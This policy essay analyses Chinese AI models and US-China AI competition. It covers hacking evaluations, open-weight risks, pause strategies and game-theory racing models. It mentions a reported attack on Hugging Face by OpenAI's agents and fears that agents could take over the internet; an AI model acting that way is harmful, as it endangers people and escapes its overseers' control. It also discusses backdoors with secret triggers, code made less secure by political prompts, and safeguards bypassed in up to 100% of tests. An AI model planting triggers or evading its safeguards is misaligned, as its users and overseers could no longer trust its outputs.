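A backdoor is hidden behavior that a secret trigger switches on. For example, a model might write sound code but insert a flaw whenever a certain phrase appears. US officials cite this possibility as a reason to restrict Chinese models. As of August 2026, nobody had publicly documented a backdoor in a major Chinese model, according to reporting by Viola Zhou of Rest of World, summarized in Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026).

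This is only moderately reassuring, because engineers can't read a model's weights the way they read a program. Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss a well-chosen trigger. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10²⁵ possible five-word triggers. Researchers are instead looking for traces that backdoors leave inside a model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) identifies several such traces as groundwork for a practical scanner.

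The developer also has reasons not to plant a backdoor, since every downloaded copy would be permanent evidence and a single discovery could ruin its business abroad. Tampering through an API would be safer because the developer could target one customer and leave no copy behind. A company that worries about sabotage is therefore better off with downloaded weights, even though it can't rule out a backdoor in them.

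CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, reports in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* that DeepSeek R1 wrote less secure code when prompts contained politically sensitive terms. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank with hawkish views on China, adds that the effect was strongest for terms related to repressed minorities and that R1 otherwise wrote code about as secure as its closest Western competitor's. These findings fall short of a backdoor, and the pattern could result from sabotage or from political training that accidentally changed the model's other behavior. CrowdStrike says similar biases could affect any language model.

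The consulting firm Booz Allen asked models to build an internal administration tool, once for an unspecified user and once for a US government agency. Three of four Chinese models made more security errors for the agency, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder made about 130% more. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote safer code for the agency than for the unspecified user. But Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had the fewest vulnerabilities overall, and Booz Allen says its evidence doesn't show deliberate sabotage. Repeating the test with Brazilian and Chinese agencies could rule out hostility to the United States as the reason, if Qwen also made more errors for them.

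American companies can manage most of these risks by checking the code a model writes, limiting its permissions and keeping it off sensitive systems. Few of these precautions help when someone else uses the model to cause harm.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

A week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint evaluation of its hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 did better than GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, but much worse than the best American models.

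| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Full code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks, out of 10 | 1 | Not reported | 6 and 7 for the two best |

ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixed it, then tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. K3 never achieved full code execution, the most severe outcome, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The Decoder, which reported the American average, suggests that K3 may have learned mostly from Claude's answers on general subjects, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests. If so, providers can partly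 control which abilities rivals gain through distillation.

The network attack, called The Last Ones, takes place in a simulated company with about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model has to explore the network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and copy out data. According to TechInformed, the later steps are longer and need more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 17 has not necessarily done half the work.

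K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, which are too few to estimate its reliability. Its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. But even a low rate can be enough for a criminal who doesn't care which company he robs. At a 10% success rate, he would have a 90% chance of getting into at least one of 22 similar networks.

Not all real networks resemble this one. The testers gave the model its initial access, and the network contained a path designed to lead to the data. Nobody was defending the network, no security software interfered, and commands that would normally set off an alarm had no consequences. The institutes concluded only that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" business systems on its own once it had access. ExploitBench also does not test whether a model can find a flaw.

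Other choices made K3 look weaker. As in CAISI's own evaluations, the American models ran without their external filters. A criminal using Claude or GPT through an API would have to get past those filters, while K3's safeguards stopped nothing, so the gap between the tools criminals can actually use is smaller than the gap between 32% and 76%. The institutes could also run only some of their tests because of how K3 was hosted, and its overall hacking score comes from ExploitBench alone.

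### Stronger open models by December

These results were out of date within weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that on August 14, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. Z.ai released the weights after outside security partners had evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

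In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compare GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be due to chance. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests and never worked against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, but others also found the model unusually strong. The security firm Irregular said that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, although it still trailed the leading models (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers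 say* (2026)).

Anthropic reported that Z.ai tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable 5 and gave up because of the safeguards. If the report is right, GLM-5.3 must have got much of its hacking ability elsewhere, so blocking distillation may delay such models but not prevent them.

Moonshot instead reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing it (AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026)), but much of that ability remained. On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model was as good as Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that Kimi succeeded in three of ten attempts on a small corporate network and Mythos 5 in two. Kimi refused none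 of the tasks, and each success cost about $42. Neither model completed the hardest network, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had already done. These networks had no active defenders either, but K3's July results clearly no longer reflect the hacking ability of the models anyone can download.

### Why nobody can take a release back

The developer of a closed model trains it to refuse harmful requests and runs filters and monitoring on its own servers. If someone gets around these protections, the developer can improve the filters, ban the user or withdraw the model.

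A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up nearly all of this control. The filters stay on the developer's servers, and people who run their own copy don't have to install any. They can also change the weights, which is where the model's training to refuse is stored. Deleting the official download doesn't delete the copies people already have. AISI therefore calls the risk from releasing a highly capable hacking model "persistent and irreversible".

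In July, CAISI asked several models sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of them than other Chinese models, but many more than the American models did, and in more detail. CAISI treats such results as a lower bound on misuse because it tested the models with their safeguards intact. But it scored only whether the models answered and how much relevant detail they gave, not whether the details were correct. The results therefore show that GLM-5.2 has weaker safeguards than the American models, but not whether it would help anyone make a biological weapon.

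Developers have to decide before release whether to leave dangerous material out of the training data, weaken particular abilities or keep the weights private. The Chinese government appears to be moving toward restricting releases. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect it to allow free release of basic models, require security reviews for frontier models and keep the most sensitive ones inside China. That would reduce misuse abroad but also take away some of the models that American companies use.

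### When a head start is enough

Defenders can prepare because stronger closed models usually come out before open ones. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3's weights came out at the end of August. If the two models are about equally good at building exploits, these defenders had more than four months before criminals could download a similar model.

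Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a patch and users install it. Suppose the head start is five months, and it takes two to find a flaw and write the patch. Users then have three months to install it. A browser that updates itself within days would be patched well in time, and a company that updates its servers every three months would be patched just in time. A hospital that updates its scanners once a year could remain exposed for nine months after the head start ends.

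If the lag shrank to four months, the company could be exposed for a month. If it grew to seven, the hospital could still be exposed for up to seven months. Slowing Chinese developers therefore helps most where users already update fairly quickly. Updating quarterly would protect the hospital far more than two extra months of American lead.

A patch can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. ExploitBench comes close to measuring how well models can use a patch this way, since it gives them the patch at the start. As open models get better at this, users who are slow to update will be in more danger, even from flaws that defenders found first.

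Competition among American companies has also shortened the head start. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in May that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview, which came out only a month earlier. OpenAI could still monitor users and block requests, so GPT-5.5's release hurt defenders less than releasing its weights would have.

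The early access is also unequal. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos, which left out many defenders abroad. Open models are useful to these defenders, and they are also cheap. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, which got further. A small security team could use GLM-5.2 to test its own network. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fight off an attack by OpenAI's agents in July.

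The cyber agencies of the United States and its four closest intelligence partners issued a call to action in June. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* interprets it to mean that the agencies no longer think they can keep these abilities from malicious users. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match today's best closed ones in 2027. Organizations that need more than a few months to update their systems can't rely on the lag between closed and open models to protect them.

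### Attacks in 2026

The clearest report of real misuse concerns Chinese state-affiliated hackers, who would probably have had a domestic model anyway. The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 found that these groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI to handle routine tasks and develop malware, according to Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). DeepSeek's models are popular with the hackers because they perform well and are easy to customize, but TeamT5 couldn't always tell which model a group had used. AI may not explain the whole increase, because the groups may also have had more staff or new orders. Still, the report shows that experienced hackers can benefit from models far below the frontier.

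There is less evidence of catastrophic attacks. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), summarizing an essay by Nathan Lambert, reports that by October 6, more than a month after the model's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes that skeptics made a similar argument about GPT-5.5, whose launch also brought no disaster. GLM-5.3 is the better test because OpenAI could monitor GPT-5.5's users.

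But a month is a short time, and investigators might not recognize such an attack. Anthropic can search its own records when someone misuses Claude, whereas Z.ai has no record of what people do with a downloaded copy, and the victim sees only the stolen data and the malware. The lack of a known disaster makes a sudden wave of successful attacks less likely, but a moderate increase in ordinary crime could easily go unnoticed.

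### Harm from openness and harm from Chinese origin

American open-weight models, like Chinese ones, cannot be recalled after release, and anyone who downloads them can remove their safeguards. Exposed servers are also a problem with both countries' models. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys studied 175,000 AI servers that were reachable from the open internet and found that Meta's Llama was the most common model on them, followed by Alibaba's Qwen2 (Kaur, 2026, *Why are Chinese AI models dominating open-source as Western labs step back*).

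Many comparisons confuse the two issues by testing open Chinese models against closed American ones. CAISI's 2025 evaluation did include an open American model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, but NIST's summary combines its results with those of three closed models. The 94% and 8% jailbreak figures therefore don't show how much of the difference came from DeepSeek's choices and how much from the closed models' better protection.

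A model's Chinese origin clearly matters for political censorship and for data sent to Chinese servers. For misuse, it matters mainly because the best open models are Chinese. If only American developers published weights, criminals might have to wait about three months longer for an equally capable free model, judging by how far Amazon's Ergo trailed the best Chinese models in December. They might wait even longer if American developers removed more of their models' hacking ability before release. CAISI could compare Ergo, gpt-oss and the latest Chinese models on the same hijacking, biology and hacking tests, first as released and then with their safeguards removed.

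## How a close follower affects the pace of American development

American developers could use a lead to make their models safer before building stronger ones, much as defenders use their head start over open models to repair software. A company with a six-month lead can spend up to six months on extra tests and repairs and still be first. If its lead shrinks to two months, it has only two months for this work. This is why some people who fear losing control of AI also worry about Chinese copying, even if they don't care which company earns the most.

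The extra time is valuable only if developers can use it well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that they could not in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own. He compares studying the alignment of those models (whether they reliably do what their developers intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, and he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

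### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to study how competition affects safety. In its model, several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

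A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about the same. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The second team therefore gains by cutting its safety and overtaking the leader only if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which means that s is higher than Δ/e.

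If taking every precaution would delay a team by a year, a six-month lead corresponds to 0.5. The table shows how risk changes with the lead, but it is not a forecast because its inputs are invented.

| Leader's lead | Chance of disaster if e = 1 | If e = 0.5 | If e = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 83% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 months | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 6 months | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 months | 33% | 0% | 0% |
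| 12 months | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In this calculation, halving the follower's enmity improves the leader's safety as much as doubling the lead, so Beijing's fear of an American victory matters more than Washington's fear of a Chinese one. American officials talk as if enmity were close to its maximum. ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) quotes the Treasury secretary as saying that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter". On the Chinese side, *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) warns that an overwhelming American lead could look like a closing window. If so, a longer lead could also make China more desperate, which would undo some of the safety the lead provided.

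Armstrong and his colleagues also found that knowing more about rivals can raise the risk. Suppose two teams have e = 1, and their capabilities can differ by up to twice what a team would gain by dropping all precautions. The average chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows either team's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. Public benchmarks and downloadable models bring the real race closer to the riskiest case, although companies still keep their strongest models secret.

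### Assumptions that determine the result

In the model, the race ends when one team wins. Real developers release new models every few months, and a company in second place can still earn billions. Anthropic describes a situation closer to the model in a paper on 2028, arguing that a government with a new AI capability could put it into military use within weeks. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding replies that general-purpose technologies have never spread through armies and economies that fast. If he is right, a country loses little by being second for a few months, and the leader can be more careful.

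The model also depends on precautions being slow. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that OpenAI could run the kind of tests that outside evaluators now perform for about $25 million, or 0.1% of the cost of a $25 billion training run. People at AI companies suggested that complexity, staff and delays would raise this to about 1%. A leading company would need almost no lead to do this testing. But the estimate covers only testing, and the extra year or two that Amodei wants would require a much larger lead.

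Finally, each team's capability is independent of the others'. The leader cannot slow its rivals by slowing down, because they learn nothing from it. This assumption is a poor fit for companies that train on Claude's answers.

### A pause with two kinds of follower

Suppose a Chinese developer is six months behind its American competitors, who then all stop improving their models for nine months. The Chinese developer catches up after six months. If it can work independently, it ends the pause three months ahead, but if it can only copy, it gets no further because it has nothing left to copy.

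Real Chinese developers lie between these extremes. Suppose a follower advancing by itself moves at a fraction f of its normal speed. If it starts L months behind and the pause lasts P months, where P is longer than L, it finishes f × (P − L) months ahead. In the table, the follower starts six months behind.

| Length of American pause | Follower that can only copy (f = 0) | Partly dependent follower (f = 1/3) | Independent follower (f = 1) |
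|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months behind | 3 months behind | 3 months behind |
| 6 months | Level | Level | Level |
| 9 months | Level | 1 month ahead | 3 months ahead |
| 12 months | Level | 2 months ahead | 6 months ahead |
| 24 months | Level | 6 months ahead | 18 months ahead |

Whether Chinese developers depend on copying American models or advance independently makes no difference to the risk of a short American pause, but it matters enormously over the one or two years that Amodei has in mind. The evidence on how much they copy therefore bears directly on whether the United States can safely slow down. If the security agencies are right that Chinese developers rely mainly on distillation, a long pause is much less dangerous than it would be against an independent rival.

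American developers would still lose their whole six-month lead in a pause, even if the follower could only copy their models. They could keep part of that lead by withholding their best models. If an American company had an unreleased model three months ahead of its public one, a developer that could copy only the public model would remain three months behind the company's best.

Epoch AI considers original research the only way a company with much less compute could overtake the leaders, since rebuilding known methods and distillation mainly help it catch up. Chinese developers do original research, so f is above zero, but they do it with far less compute, so f is probably below one. Catching up would also leave them better placed to take the lead with their own invention, and a single breakthrough during the pause could matter more than their average speed.

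Nobody has measured f, but a pause would help measure it. After seven months, the Americans could check whether Chinese models had slowed after reaching the old frontier. If they had not, the Americans would be about a month behind, plus the time it took to restart. This is much less risky than committing to a two-year pause in advance. A delay by one company would reveal very little, because Chinese developers could keep learning from the other American companies.

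### What Amodei proposes and what Anthropic has done

Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026 because companies use it to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is July's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He fears that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

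Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside every frontier company, companies in democratic countries to coordinate their pace, and governments to seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian states. According to Bauschard, Amodei thinks that until there is such an agreement, democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead. If they slowed down more, Chinese projects could pull ahead. Amodei argues that these projects would take risks that American companies avoid or, if their AI did work safely, could use it to dominate democracies militarily.

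In the November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". But he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Better security also protects the lead, since anyone who stole the weights would catch up at once. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his claim that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei adds that they are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

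If democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead, they can gain at most six to 12 months by these figures, but he wants a year or two. Getting the rest would require an agreement with China or a longer lead, which helps explain why he combines talks with pressure. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* reports that he favors limits on distillation and chip exports as ways to slow AI development worldwide.

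### How much time the delays would buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a computer model of AI progress to estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic has not stopped its other research, so it can keep improving its methods while the training run waits. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the postponement.

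Waiting periods would have a larger effect. Amodei suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve future ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's forecasting model to estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence, so the two sets of estimates are not independent.

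| Measure | What it delays | Median or modeled delay | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
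| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The waiting-period estimates assume that companies apply the wait to every new model. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

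A measure that gains little time also gives up little of the lead. If the six-week delay sets Anthropic back by only two or three days, Chinese competition is no reason to oppose it. The longest delay in the table, about five months, is shorter than the lead Amodei claims but longer than the two or three months by which Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed on one public index. The case for acting without China therefore depends on which estimate of the lag is right.

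A long waiting period could also help copiers, because Amodei's rule limits research use but not sales. If an American company released a model 30 days after training it, a Chinese developer could collect the model's answers to train its own model while the American company was still waiting to use the original for research. Regulators could prevent this by delaying release for as long as they delay research use.

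The AI Futures Project thinks that making superintelligent AI safe with high confidence will take many years, longer than any plausible American lead. It therefore doubts that a slowdown within that lead would be enough. On this view, a close follower matters less than it seems, because even a follower a year behind would force the United States to seek an agreement.

### Racing OpenAI or racing China

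Many critics think American companies are mostly racing one another. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes a handful of companies competing for market share and investors' money, and notes that Anthropic was winning when Amodei called for a slowdown. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September and accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (quoted in Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). Amodei's own figures suggest that Anthropic's closest rivals are American.

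In the racing model, though, the closest rival doesn't always limit the leader's safety the most. Armstrong and his colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the calculation also works with different ones. Suppose an American rival is two months behind with an enmity of 0.25, and a Chinese rival is six months behind with an enmity of 1. If full precautions again took a year, the leader could choose a safety level of up to 0.67 against the American rival, but only 0.5 against the Chinese one. If their enmities were equal, the American rival would set the lower limit, and removing the Chinese one would not affect the leader's choice.

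*‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei within a day of his September essay. China had agreed to nothing, which suggests that the companies were waiting largely for one another. But agreeing in public is easy, and Amodei's plan promised to preserve the American lead. eWeek's *Anthropic CEO* reports that in January, he and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had said they were open to slowing down if Chinese companies would too.

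Anthropic's delay is better evidence because the company gave something up by delaying. It went ahead in the same month that Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro, when the Chinese lag on that public index was unusually short. A close Chinese follower evidently did not rule out a six-week delay, though Anthropic had just strengthened its position with Claude Fable 5.2. Such a follower might still rule out a delay of six months.

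Chinese pressure is easier to see in Washington. In June, Seth (2026) reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* that Bessent had called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI. ChinaTechNews reports that President Trump has issued similar warnings, largely to people who want to slow AI or the construction of data centers. This pressure also affects competition among American companies. Amodei says that some ways for companies to coordinate their pace are legally difficult and need government support. If fear of China makes officials withhold that support, American companies will keep racing one another partly because of China, even if their managers never consider Kimi.

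Companies' internal records could show whether American or Chinese rivals put more pressure on them to move quickly. Researchers could look for times when a company shortened its safety tests or moved up a launch, and check whether an American or a Chinese rival had just released a model. If managers hurried after a new GPT but not after Kimi K3, domestic competition would be the main cause. The outside evaluators who have begun working inside Anthropic may be able to see such records, and could publish a summary without revealing product plans.

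### Whether China would slow down too

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of AI development. Parekh summarized the official response in September as "Washington and Beijing pass". The two governments have since taken steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which would not slow development.

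Chinese developers have taken some safety precautions before releasing models. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, and Moonshot weakened K3.1 Pro's hacking skills before publishing it. These measures limited what outsiders could do with the finished models but didn't slow the training of better ones. Scholars at Fudan University recognize that a pause would require both countries to participate, but they also describe Anthropic's interest in one as part of a broader strategy that includes defense work and lobbying. Such suspicion could make an offer to slow down together harder to believe.

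People who want Chinese restraint disagree about whether the United States should move first. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) argues that Washington must seriously pursue reciprocal limits if it is considering a slowdown. Lifland's group would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then resume slowly if talks failed. With a six-month lead, the United States would have about six months to negotiate before even an independent follower passed it. According to EconoTimes, Amodei said a temporary halt might be worth considering if other major countries joined, but he doubted an agreement would last.

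China's willingness to agree to stop development may depend on how much its developers copy. A developer that can only copy would stall soon after catching up, so it would lose little by promising to stop there, whereas one that could continue alone would give up a chance to lead. Both would want the agreement to start after they had caught up, while the United States would want it to start before then.

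## What it would mean for China to win

How willing a government is to slow down depends on what it thinks it would lose by coming second. The White House treats that loss as enormous. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), it described "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and said the United States had to win, as it had won the space race. When the plan came out, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning "non-negotiable", according to the law firm Katten. But everyone could tell that the United States had won the space race when its astronauts walked on the Moon in 1969. AI has no obvious finish line, so people who agree that China must not win may fear different events.

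### The case for treating AI as a race

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, gives the most detailed version of the argument. Anthropic expects AI to be powerful enough by 2028 to change the balance between countries. Authoritarian governments have always needed many people to watch and punish their citizens, and the company fears that AI could do this work instead. The first country to build a model also gets to use it first. If a Chinese developer had built a model like Mythos Preview before an American one did, the Chinese state could have searched American infrastructure for flaws that nobody had yet fixed. A lead could also grow by itself, since a company with more computing power can run more experiments, find better methods and use its models to help design the next ones.

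Anthropic describes two possible versions of 2028. In one, the United States has cut off most distillation and chip smuggling, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, Chinese models are a few months behind, but Chinese companies and government bodies adopt AI faster, and China sells its models cheaply abroad. Anthropic regards the second outcome as a serious defeat for democracies, even though China never builds the best model. The company is therefore wary of the word "race", which it says wrongly suggests a finish line. It prefers to describe a continuing contest over the ability of models, their use at home, their sale abroad and each country's political stability, and it considers model ability the most important.

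### Four meanings of winning

China could win in at least four senses, and fast-following helps it more with some than with others.

| What winning means | What fast-following does for China | What China would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a decisive capability first | Shortens the time the leader has to exploit it | An original breakthrough |
| Holding the larger market | Lets Chinese companies sell similar models for less | Enough chips to serve the customers |
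| Gaining more from use across the economy | Gives Chinese businesses good models soon after American ones | Factories and offices reorganized around AI |
| Holding military advantage | Gets better models to the PLA sooner | Sensor data, tested systems and trained officers |

A decisive capability is one that lets its first owner stay ahead for good, such as AI that improves itself faster than any rival can follow. A company that only copies cannot get there first, but it may catch up before the leader's advantage becomes permanent. Suppose the leader needs nine months to turn a breakthrough into a lasting advantage. A follower four months behind would catch up in time, but a follower two years behind would not. Extending the American lead from four months to two years would therefore change the outcome only if the leader needed more than four months and less than two years, and nobody knows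 whether it would. Copying might also fail when it mattered most, because a company that believed it had a decisive model would have good reason not to sell access to it.

Market share makes the competition look more hostile than it is, because one country's share can rise only if another's falls. Suppose American companies have 80% of a $100 billion market and Chinese companies have the rest. If cheap Chinese models help the market grow to $200 billion and the American share falls to 60%, China's share doubles, but American sales still rise from $80 billion to $120 billion. If the market did not grow, the same change in share would cost American companies $20 billion in sales. Anthropic's twelvefold growth in a year suggests that the first case is closer to what has happened so far, although its sales might have grown even faster without Chinese competition.

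China's gains from using AI in the wider economy may not hurt Americans. A Chinese hospital that schedules its operations better doesn't harm an American one, though a more efficient Chinese steel mill may take customers from a mill in Ohio. If Jeffrey Ding is right that widespread use determines national power over decades, economic adoption is the most important way to win and the one that depends least on having the best model. Anthropic worries about a scenario in which China adopts AI faster. Ding replies in ChinAI that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, despite having suppliers as strong as Alibaba. His comparison concerns an older technology, but it is based on measurement rather than a scenario.

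Anthropic claims that armies could deploy new AI capabilities within weeks. Ding traces this claim to a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the time needed to develop and test weapons has shrunk to weeks. His own research found that electricity changed armies over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. Both may be right, since a drone unit at war can install new software in weeks, but an army cannot reorganize its supply system that fast. Copying American models can help the PLA much more with the software than with the reorganization.

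### How much should China's gains count?

Americans could gain from replication while China gained more. Political scientists have argued since the 1980s about how much that should matter. Liberals in this debate assume that governments care about absolute gains, meaning how much better off their own country becomes. Realists say that governments also worry about relative gains, meaning how their gains compare with other countries', because no world government would protect them if a rival used its larger gain to attack. *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (Grieco 1988) defends the realist side and quotes Kenneth Waltz's remark that insecure states must ask "Who will gain more?"

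Grieco expressed this concern in a formula, which Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, discusses in detail:

U = V − k(W − V).

U is the overall value of the arrangement to a country, V is the country's own gain, W is its rival's gain, and k is the weight the country puts on the difference between the two gains. Suppose replication gives the United States 3 units of benefit and China 5. Then U = 3 + k(3 − 5) = 3 − 2k, so replication is a net benefit to the United States if k is below 1.5 and a net threat if k is above 1.5. The table shows U for other values of China's gain.

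| Weight on the difference (k) | U if China gains 1 | U if China gains 5 | U if China gains 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | −3 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| 2 | 7 | −1 | −9 |

Replication is a threat only if China gains more than the United States does, however large k is. The claim that any Chinese gain is an American loss is therefore more extreme than Grieco's realism. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) explains that this claim holds when two countries divide something fixed, because a better deal for one is then a worse deal for the other. That is true of a contract to supply a foreign government with AI, but not of a published training method, which both countries can use.

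Lieshout objects that Grieco ignores what would happen without the arrangement. If a common enemy would otherwise destroy a country, it may sensibly join an alliance that helps its partner more. The same objection applies to Chinese AI, since its developers would have made progress without copying. If they would have gained 4 of their 5 units anyway, replication adds only 1, and the first column of results in the table applies. Replication is then good for the United States at any value of k, provided that Americans would not have gained their 3 units without it.

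#### What determines k

*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) traces a country's concern with relative gains (k) to the constraints it faces, especially whether a rival can turn its gains into force. If war is too destructive to be worth starting, a rival's extra wealth is not very dangerous, and k should be close to zero. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, which would make an all-out war disastrous for either side. But those weapons have not prevented cyberattacks, and they might not prevent a war over Taiwan, so k can't be zero.

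Powell's argument also implies that k should differ between uses of AI. Suppose 4 of China's 5 units come from cheaper office work and better-run factories, where k is 0.2, and 1 comes from hacking tools, where k is 3. All 3 American units are civilian. The civilian part is worth 3 − 0.2 × (4 − 3) = 2.8 to the United States, and the hacking part is worth 0 − 3 × (1 − 0) = −3. The total is −0.2, so replication does slight harm even though four-fifths of China's gain is almost harmless. If China's gain from hacking tools were a third smaller, the total would be 0.8. A modest change in what Chinese hackers or soldiers get from the models can therefore matter more to the United States than a large change in what Chinese factories get.

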